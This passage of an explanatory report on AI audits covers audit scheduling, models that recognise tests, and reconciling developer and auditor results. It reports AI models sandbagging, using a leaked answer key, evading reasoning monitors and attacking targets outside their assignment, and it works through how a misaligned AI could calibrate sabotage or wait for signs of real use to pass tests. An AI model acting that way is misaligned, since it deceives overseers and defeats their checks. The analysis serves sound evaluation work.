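They ran these against five audit policies, 30 times each. The table gives the average number of rounds before the one in which the auditor flagged the company, for three of the behaviours.

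| Audit policy | Constant exaggeration | Shrinking the sample | Exaggeration between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in the sixth round | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, disclosed in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never |
| Two audits, then every round once a gap exceeds four points | 4.0 | Never | Never |

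Audits every third round also caught cherry-picking after 2.7 rounds on average. Delay took 6.4, counting any run without a detection as 12.

None of the audit policies caught the company that knew the audit dates. Choosing the dates at random did not help because the auditor disclosed them, so the company only had to report honestly in the audited rounds. The policy of stepping up audits after a suspicious result also failed, because both scheduled audits found honest reports and so never led to extra audits.

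The researchers then kept the four random dates private and tried two strategies for a company that didn't know them. The company either exaggerated in every round, or guessed four dates, reported honestly on those and exaggerated in the other rounds. The auditor caught both strategies in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 and 2.1 rounds respectively. A guesser escapes only by getting all four dates right, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12. The auditor can safely announce how many audits there will be and how it will draw the dates, as long as it keeps the dates themselves secret.

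### Why sample size needs its own rule

Keeping test dates secret would not have caught the company that shrank its sample. With 1,000 cases and a figure near 50%, the auditor flags any gap above 3.1 points. With 100 cases the margin grows to 9.8 points, so the auditor attributes a five-point exaggeration to chance. Burnat and Davidson prove that this trick can pass an audit in every round. In their simulation, the auditor that stepped up its checks noticed the five-point gap and audited eight rounds in all, but the gap fell within the wider margin each time.

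A minimum sample closes this loophole. For a figure near 50%, a sample of at least 385 cases can detect a five-point gap, and the simulated minimum of 500 reduces the margin of error to 4.4 points. If an AI developer reports how often its filters stop jailbreaks, for example, the audit contract could require at least 500 attempts. But the rule also flags an honest company that has only 200 cases to report, so the auditor should treat a small sample as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of cheating.

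Checking more often also raises more false alarms. When the researchers simulated an honest company with ordinary sampling error, the auditor wrongly flagged about 5% of audited reports. A stricter threshold kept the chance of any false alarm during a whole run to 6.5% or less. But with audits every third round, the auditor then took 4.2 rounds to detect cherry-picking instead of 2.7.

### What the simulation leaves out

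The simulated company gains nothing from misreporting, loses nothing when the auditor flags it, and never changes its behavior in response. The simulation therefore cannot show how many audits would deter a real company, which is the main question in the inspection theories of Lazear and of Varas and colleagues. The auditor also knows the true figure exactly, which no tester of an AI model does. The simulation includes only one figure and ignores new versions of the AI model. Burnat and Davidson chose the five-point exaggeration to trigger the effects they wanted to study, and they don't estimate how often real companies behave this way. Their results are best read as a test of audit designs, showing that a schedule can be exploited but not whether any company would exploit it.

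### The odds with four secret audits

Four secret audits in 12 rounds will almost certainly catch a company that misreports all the time, but a company that does it rarely has a good chance of getting away with it. If it misreports in *s* rounds, and an audit of any of those rounds would expose it, the probability that all four audits miss is

$$\frac{\binom{12-s}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}}.$$

The fraction is the number of ways to place all four audits in honest rounds, divided by the total number of ways to place them.

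| Rounds with misreporting | Escapes four secret audits | Escapes if each round has a separate one-in-three chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 42% | 44% |
| 3 | 25% | 30% |
| 6 | 3% | 9% |
| 9 | 0% | 3% |

The last column is for an auditor who decides separately for each round whether to audit, so the company never knows that the audits are over. With exactly four audits, the company would have, on average, between one and two rounds at the end when it knew it wouldn't be audited. The drawback of deciding separately is that companies that cheat persistently escape detection a little more often.

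Suppose each round is a month, and a developer cuts back its monitoring only in the month of a big launch, when everyone is busy. Four secret audits a year would miss this two times out of three. After three such years, there would still be a 30% chance that no audit had caught it. Catching a one-month lapse nine times out of ten would take 11 secret audits a year. Fewer audits would be needed if the launch itself always triggered one that month and the others stayed secret. Protected logs would help even more.

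### Continuously

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with evaluators working inside the company indefinitely and publishing detailed reports at least every quarter. They argue that companies change their models, tools and monitoring too quickly for any finding to last. Evaluators who stay can look into a change when it happens and start investigating an incident without negotiating a new agreement. They also have to learn the company's systems only once, and they can check whether a repair works and keeps working. During METR's pilot, Anthropic fixed a bug that had left some of its agents unmonitored within a day of METR finding it, but evaluators who leave after three weeks cannot tell whether a later update brings the bug back.

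Regulators in other industries already station inspectors on site. American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present, each US nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

Charnock and colleagues propose periodic reviews, with extra ones after triggering events, as a stopgap where continuous assessment is not yet possible, for instance because there are too few evaluators. They want each review to end when the evaluators have answered their questions, not on a fixed day, because the work can take longer than planned. The Hugging Face investigation took six days on site, though OpenAI and the investigators had planned two. Charnock and colleagues insist that the stopgap gives much less assurance than continuous access and should lead to it.

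AI companies have begun to move in this direction. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months, according to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The post welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. OpenAI knows when Apollo's stay will end and can decide whether to invite the team back.

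Continuous access takes up the time of evaluators, who are scarce, and those who share an office with a company's staff for years may grow reluctant to embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere should review the findings from time to time. Employees may also watch their words or move sensitive conversations to channels that the evaluators cannot see. Even a team that is always present can't read everything. If staff can predict that it checks the alerts on Mondays, they can prepare, so the evaluators should choose at random which days and records to examine.

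Continuous access makes most sense for monitoring, permissions and similar practices. It would be wasteful to station biologists in every company all year to test a skill they can test from outside in a few weeks.

### Do AI developers ease off between tests?

There is no direct public evidence that an AI developer has eased off between scheduled tests. The argument that one might do so rests on theory, simulations and the behavior of nursing homes, polluters and restaurants. METR's pilot found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring, but nothing suggests that Anthropic tightened its monitoring for the visit or relaxed it afterwards.

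There is no good evidence of steady effort either. Few AI companies have had regular outside reviews for long enough to show a pattern, and outsiders have not had daily records like those economists used to find that nursing homes added staff as an inspection approached. Embedded evaluators could now collect such records. If a company logs how many alerts its staff read each day and how long each took, the evaluators could compare the weeks before a scheduled review with the rest of the year. It would be the first direct evidence of the problem if staff did more before every review and less afterward, while level effort over several reviews would be a good reason to worry less about companies knowing the dates in advance.

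## Allowing for models that recognise a test

When a model recognises a test and acts differently, an outside evaluator who repeats the test will probably get the same misleading result as the developer, even if nobody at the company has gamed the test.

### Recognition, changed behaviour and underperformance

Recognising a test does not by itself make the results misleading, since a model that identifies a maths exam still has to do the maths. Results become misleading when the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test, and researchers can check for this directly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and counted how often it then acted covertly. Removing the passages about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered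 it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately gives worse answers than it could. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early case. Claude 3.7 had read that a high biology score would prevent its release, and it planned to get some answers wrong. It then guessed that the set-up was a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers. The evaluators saw an honest performance that the model might not have given if it had believed its release was at stake.

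Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the oddly specific questions that it was facing a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

A model doesn't need to be conscious to recognise a test and behave differently during it. Kovařík and colleagues compare this behaviour with Volkswagen's diesel software, which detected emissions tests and switched the engine to a cleaner mode. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI developer can get a similar result by accident.

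### How training teaches it

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model high scores. Working out what the scorer checks often raises scores, so training can strengthen that habit. Training tasks also resemble tests, since both tend to be self-contained problems with checkable answers.

Selection can make even something that does not reason behave differently during tests. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to avoid organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they checked the copying rate in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

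In March 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of how o3, by then an old model, had come to mention tests in its reasoning. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During a stage of training aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training, the share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though its training had included no alignment scenarios.

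OpenAI also tracked a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the work. Metagaming became more common on both capability and alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because in one scenario the length hardly changed while metagaming kept increasing. In another scenario, the model's reasoning about being evaluated grew over training when the researchers told it that a high score would block its release, but not when they said a low score would.

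Later safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. In a scenario with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs. In a scenario about falsifying logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether o3 had learned to behave well in the log scenario for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its other reasons.

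### What the 2026 system cards report

Newer models mention tests more often. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The replayed tasks are past coding jobs by OpenAI's staff that the company had its models redo. Apollo Research built the scenarios to bring out deception and sabotage.

| Model | Setting | Runs in which the reasoning mentioned being evaluated |
|---|---|---|
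| Various models | The original coding jobs | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding jobs | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding jobs | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these scenarios were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment. Apollo had only three days for testing, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them.

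GPT-6.2 Astra continued the trend in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. It scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. thezvi takes the similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading. That is plausible, but the published scores are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

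Counting written mentions of a test also misses cases where the model recognises the test without saying so. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. Using a newer method that translates internal activity into text, Anthropic found such signs on about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

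### The evaluation differential

The rate of recognition does not tell a regulator how much to discount a score. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose measuring the change in behaviour instead:

$$\text{ED} = P_T - P_D.$$

*P*<sub>T</sub> is how often the model does something under test-like conditions, and *P*<sub>D</sub> is how often it does the same thing, on the same tasks, in conditions like ordinary use. Each behaviour needs its own figure, because a model might write code equally well in both settings but deceive people less often in tests.

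Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer has promised a rate of at most 10% in use. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −0.20 and the rate in use is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%. That is above the promised limit, even though the test result was below it.

Running the same test more often does not show whether a model behaves differently when tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that even an average over test-like and ordinary conditions cannot show this. A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other averages 50%, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. Most evaluators do not have even that average, because they sample only test-like conditions.

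How much of a safety claim survives depends on its form:

| Claim | Example | What remains if the model acts differently in tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something | "It can find security flaws" | The claim stands, because the model did it |
| The model does something at a certain rate | "It misleads users in 2% of tasks" | A figure for the test, which limits the real rate only if the direction of the difference is known |
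| The rate is below a limit | "It misleads users in fewer than 10% of tasks" | Possibly nothing, since the true rate may be above the limit |
| Any claim for which nobody can measure the difference | A score on a puzzle that exists only as a test | An open question until somebody finds a way to measure it |

To measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, an auditor writes down the exact claim being tested, builds a version of each task that looks like ordinary use, and runs the same model on both versions. The auditor then removes the cues that might reveal the test, one at a time, to see which of them change the behaviour, and revises the claim to fit the evidence. Both versions must be scored by the same rule, or a change in scoring could be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

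Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied this only to incidents that companies had already published, and could not calculate the differential for any of them. The o3 experiment comes closest, but even without test-related reasoning, a test is not ordinary use. Also, if the developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, it can choose conditions in which the model looks good, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors to be able to challenge the choice.

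### If an AI were trying to pass

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to ask what a test would show if an AI chose its behaviour in order to pass. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if the assistant inserts no security flaws, uses it for 10,000 real jobs. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it aims to insert flaws in real jobs.

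People often reason about tests as if a misaligned AI would insert flaws at a fixed rate. If that rate were 1%, the AI would pass all 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 attempts, so a clean record would be excellent evidence of safety. But if the AI always knows when it is being tested, it will behave well until its release. The company then learns nothing from the clean record, and the chance of misalignment is still 50%.

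If the AI can never tell tests from real jobs, it has to choose one rate of sabotage, *p*, for both. Say that it gains 1 from each flaw in real use and nothing from honest work. It will maximise

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p,$$

which is its chance of passing multiplied by the number of flaws it can then expect to insert. The best *p* is 1 in 1,001. The AI passes about 37% of the time and then inserts about 10 flaws. A clean record lowers the company's estimate of misalignment from 50% to about 27%.

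Running ten times as many tests would not improve that estimate, because the AI would sabotage a tenth as often and still pass about 37% of the time. But it would insert about one flaw instead of ten, so realistic tests can limit the harm an AI does even when they fail to expose it. If honest work were worth more to the AI than about a thousandth of a successful flaw, it would do best under 1,000 tests never to sabotage anything.

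The harder case is an AI that only sometimes gets a clear sign of whether it is in a test or in real use. If real jobs often contain such a sign, an AI that sees none will infer that it is probably in a test and behave well. It can wait for a sign of real use before misbehaving, so it never fails a test, however many the company runs. If clear signs appear mainly in tests, the AI may take their absence to mean real use and misbehave during a test that lacks them, which gives the company a chance of catching it.

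Test designers therefore have to remove mistakes that give a test away and also include whatever would convince a model that it is in real use. But realism doesn't help with sabotage that the evaluator would mistake for an honest error, since an AI could do that in both tests and real jobs.

These models are deliberately simple: the AI in them calculates perfectly, remembers nothing between jobs and has goals only about what happens after release. Nobody has shown that current systems have such goals. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about the model as results about the world. Their calculations are most useful for finding hidden assumptions in an argument that a system is safe because it passed its tests.

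### Remedies and their limits

**More realistic scenarios** are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to build. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and the model sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. More capable AI will help testers write better scenarios but will also be better at recognising them as tests, and nobody knows which effect will be larger. A company can also restrict its product to jobs that resemble the tests.

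**Replaying real use** tests models on past conversations instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each write a new one. Another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

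To check the realism, OpenAI showed Sol the original and the replayed version of a task and asked which was real. Sol picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. That is a good result, but Sol is the older model, and Astra may notice things that Sol misses. The monitor also judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the drop in flags may therefore come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated.

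**Testing checkpoints during training** can show a model starting to recognise tests while it still writes this down. Anyone who tested only the finished o3 would have taken the log-falsification scenario for a success. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tracked how often the model acted on its reasoning about oversight as training went on, partly because the model may later stop writing such reasoning down. An early checkpoint differs from the released model, so its results can give reason to suspect a problem in the final version but can't confirm one.

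**Reading internal activity** can reveal that a model recognised a test even when its text never mentions it. Researchers can also suppress the activity linked to recognition and see whether behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. But signs of recognition do not prove that the model acted on it, and the methods for reading internal activity are uncertain.

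**Changing the methods** is necessary because a developer can train against any published detector, even unintentionally. If an evaluator announces that it will count how often a model writes that it is in a test, penalising such remarks in training will lower the count, but the model may still recognise tests silently. A detector that reads internal activity has the same weakness if training rewards a model for not triggering it. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for deceptive reasoning eventually hid the signs but kept the behaviour.

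A company can also do this indirectly, by changing its training until the detector stops finding anything, which selects for models that the detector cannot read. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest regularly replacing detection methods and withholding parts of them, though secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the methods work. While models still write down much of their reasoning, OpenAI is using it to validate other detectors.

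Most of these remedies need the developer's help:

| Remedy | What an outsider can do alone | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic scenarios | Write them and run them through the ordinary interface | The model's reasoning, to see whether it noticed |
| Replaying real use | Replay conversations that users donate | A representative sample of its traffic |
| Testing during training | Nothing | The checkpoints |
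| Reading or suppressing internal activity | Study models with published weights | Access to the internal activity, or a version of the model with recognition suppressed |
| Changing methods | Keep new scenarios and detectors private | Evidence that it did not train on the detectors |

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show the evaluators don't need it. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators check a model's alignment throughout its life, and whether today's methods will keep working on more capable models.

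### What test results are still worth

Some evaluators think testing keeps most of its value despite this problem. Conrad Stosz of the evaluation nonprofit Transluce told NPR that test results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its systems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said there was "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs do not game their tasks for any very long-term goal. If he is right, no AI yet behaves like the strategist in the game-theoretic model.

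Tests also keep finding faults in models that recognise tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In the UK institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

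Bad results are usually more trustworthy than good ones, because a model that misbehaves during a test has at least shown that it can. But a model may also act carelessly because it believes its environment is simulated. The UK institute said that its evidence would be notably weaker if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be simulated. It added that in earlier security incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their assignment, so Astra might do the same in a realistic setting.

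Clean results need more careful interpretation. In June, when GPT-5.6 Sol was openly breaking rules in tests, METR wrote that much better behaviour from future models could make it more worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. In September, OpenAI reported a test that offered models a forbidden shortcut during very hard hacking tasks. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objected that Astra had reasoned about grading in at least half of its runs. OpenAI thinks this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was meant to be impossible, and it had not trained Astra on the test. It still says that the result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

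A developer can support a clean result by repeating the test while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The model had called out tests, or refused to continue with them, about 13% of the time. With recognition suppressed, it misbehaved more in some cases but was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that the mechanism was harmless and that recognising a test made the model's ethical principles more prominent. But it could not rule out that recognition accounted for part of the model's low rate of deception.

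## Combining the two sets of results into one judgement

Even when a developer and an outside evaluator both test a model and report honestly, a company's board may still be unsure whether to release it. The two sets of results may come from different versions of the model, or differ for reasons that neither report explains.

### Matching the two tests

Two results are comparable only if both teams tested the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and tools, and tried about as hard to draw out its abilities.

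Safeguards are easy to misjudge because a company may apply them to some users and not others. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on chats with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account would presumably have found the filters working and learned nothing about the contractors' chats.

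A developer and an outside auditor can appear to disagree when they have assessed different models. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR later put the figure at 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its estimate included new models Anthropic had not released.

If the set-ups differ and nobody can repeat the full tests, both teams can run a small common set of tasks with identical prompts and tools. A difference in their scores on those tasks suggests a fault in how one team runs or marks its tests.

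### Correcting the developer's count

Suppose a developer runs its model through 10,000 simulated office jobs, or episodes, and its automatic grader flags the model as dishonest in 200 of them (2.0%). An auditor cannot reread all 10,000, so it picks 500 episodes at random and marks them by hand. The developer's grader had flagged 10 of the 500. The auditor agrees with all 10 and finds 8 that the grader missed.

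The sample is a twentieth of the total, so 8 misses suggest about 160 overall. Adding these to the 200 flags gives 360 dishonest episodes, or 3.6%. Financial auditors make the same correction when they check some of a client's invoices against its books and project the average error onto the rest. They call it the difference estimator:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(A_i - D_i).$$

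*D*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the developer's grader flagged episode *i* and 0 if it did not, and *A*<sub>i</sub> is the auditor's mark for the same episode. *N* is the 10,000 episodes and *S* is the auditor's sample of *n* = 500. The developer's rate is 2.0%, the average difference in the sample is 8/500, or 1.6%, and the sum is 3.6%. The usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. Here *s* is about 0.125, so the margin is 1.1 percentage points.

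The auditor could also ignore the developer's grader and use only its own sample, in which it found 18 dishonest episodes in 500. That again gives 3.6%, but with a margin of 1.6 points, and the auditor would have to mark about 1,100 episodes to reduce the margin to 1.1 points. The developer's grader helps because it has already covered all 10,000 episodes, so the estimate no longer depends on how many flagged episodes happen to land in the sample. If the sample had by luck contained 14 flagged episodes, all flagged correctly, plus the same 8 misses, the sample alone would have given 4.4%, but the corrected figure would still have been 3.6%.

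If the auditor also rejects 3 of the 10 flags, the average difference falls to 5/500 and the corrected rate to 3.0%. The margin widens to 1.3 points because the two graders now disagree on 11 episodes instead of 8. If a developer's grader is inaccurate enough, the auditor gets a better estimate by ignoring it.

With only 8 misses, the symmetrical margin is rough, and an exact calculation gives a range of about 2.7% to 5.1%. If the company's policy sets a limit of, say, 3%, the developer's own figure passes, but the corrected one might be above or below the limit. The auditor would need to mark about 1,700 episodes to shrink the margin to 0.6 points, enough to separate 3.6% from 3.0%. Until then, it seems right to compare the top of the range with the limit, since otherwise a company benefits from giving its auditor too little time.

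The auditor should draw the sample itself, after the developer's grader has finished, and mark the episodes without seeing the grader's marks.

### What regrading cannot repair

Regrading can correct the marks but not a biased choice of episodes. Suppose the developer ran 12,000 episodes and left out the 2,000 hardest, in which the model was dishonest a fifth of the time. The true total is then 360 + 400 = 760 out of 12,000, or 6.3%, but the auditor would still report 3.6%, give or take 1.1 points. Marking all 10,000 remaining episodes by hand would remove the margin of error but not the bias from the missing ones.

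Regrading also fails if both graders miss the same problems, for instance because both rely on the model's written reasoning. It fails too if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

An outside auditor needs a list of every run and some tests of its own. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only regraded that system's records might have missed them, because the records contain only what the system detected.

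The outsider's own results should appear beside the corrected figure, without averaging the two. Suppose the outsider designed its scenarios to be harder, and the model is dishonest in 9% of them. The midpoint between that and the corrected 3.6% doesn't describe any real set of jobs. Anyone who needs a single rate has to weight the two by how often each kind of job comes up. If the harder kind makes up a tenth of real use, the rate is 0.9 × 3.6% + 0.1 × 9%, or about 4.1%.

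### When the two results disagree

When the two sets of results differ, chance is the quickest explanation to check. If a model solves 12 of the developer's 100 hacking tasks and 20 of the outside auditor's 100, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it may be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks each and the same success rates, the margin falls to about 3 points and the gap needs another explanation.

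The teams can then swap tests, each running the other's tasks with its own prompts and tools. Some invented results for a hacking test show why this is worth the trouble:

| | Developer's tasks | Outsider's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's set-up | 30% | 45% |
| Outsider's set-up | 14% | 29% |

Before the swap, the developer had reported 30% and the outsider 29%. These results seemed to confirm each other only because two differences happened to cancel. The outsider's tasks were 15 points easier, but its set-up drew out 16 points less of the model's skill. With the developer's set-up, the model can solve 45% of the outsider's tasks, which neither team had reported. Agreement between two tests therefore deserves nearly as much checking as disagreement.

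Gaming is the last explanation to consider, because the others are more common and easier to check. If the model does unusually well on the developer's tasks no matter who runs them, giving fresh versions of the tasks to both that model and a control model can show whether the cause is contamination or an easy test. A pattern across many tests is also informative. If the differences were random, the developer's figure would be the more flattering one about half the time, and this would happen in ten tests out of ten only about once in a thousand times.

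On tests where a high score looks good, an outsider might score lower than the developer simply because it had less time. On tests of dangerous skills, a low score looks good, and the suspicious result is the outsider scoring higher. The developer knows the model better and has had longer with it, so it should get the higher score. If an outsider with four days gets more hacking skill out of a model than the company that built it, the company's own testing was either poor or half-hearted.

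### Reaching a verdict

The board or regulator can reach one judgement without combining the results into one number, by listing the claims that the release depends on and marking each as supported, contradicted or untested. The case for release is then about as strong as its weakest essential claim, so a good result on honesty can't compensate for an untested claim about biological weapons.

Which figure to use depends on the claim. For a dangerous skill, the highest score counts, whichever team got it, as long as the model didn't cheat and the grader worked. For the rate of a bad behaviour, the corrected rate is the best starting point, alongside the worst rate from the outside auditor's tests. For a safeguard, one successful attack outweighs any number of failed ones until the developer has fixed the weakness and the outside auditor has attacked it again.

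Verdicts also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that the filters stop jailbreaks might depend on the company keeping the same filters and applying them to every account.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's account of its own risks several times, and these reviews are the best public record for comparing an outsider's judgement with a developer's. The first, a trial run, was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

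By May 2026, METR had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, meaning the use of AI to do AI research (METR, 2026). A large part of the problem was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought gave little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could fully automate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, such as internal test suites.

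The dispute intensified after the next report. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. According to the August 2026 report, Anthropic's models had not reached this threshold. Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim, and four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it.

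METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of two documents METR published on 5 November, estimated how much AI R&D at Anthropic had sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main measurement: scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering its other evidence, METR thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and it attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

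In the companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR wrote that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

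Timing explains only part of this disagreement. Two of the three unreleased models in METR's data finished training after the August report's cut-off date, so Anthropic could not have counted them. But METR had also read a private version of the report and was criticising what the public one conveyed about that period.

Anthropic did not contest the main findings. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's report may have hastened that statement,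 but the company was already planning its own analysis.

### Redaction in practice

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

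The earlier reviews show how much this varies:

| Published in 2026 | What METR reviewed | What METR had to go on | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Five passages |
| May | Automated research, February risk report | The report, plus some non-public evidence from other projects | No passages that Anthropic asked METR to comment on |
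| October | Misalignment, August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Nothing |
| November | The pace of AI research at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only the company's report to work from and call their review relatively lightweight. An unredacted review may therefore mean only that the reviewer saw little worth hiding. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from four companies, and apart from the exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

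McCandlish objected to giving rivals a roadmap partly on safety grounds, since faster rivals would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The argument has some force, but it only justifies keeping the details from rivals. It isn't a reason to stop a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, from reading the 100-page version and reporting whether it reaches the same conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text of an audit to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress demand it by subpoena.

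### Access is not evidence

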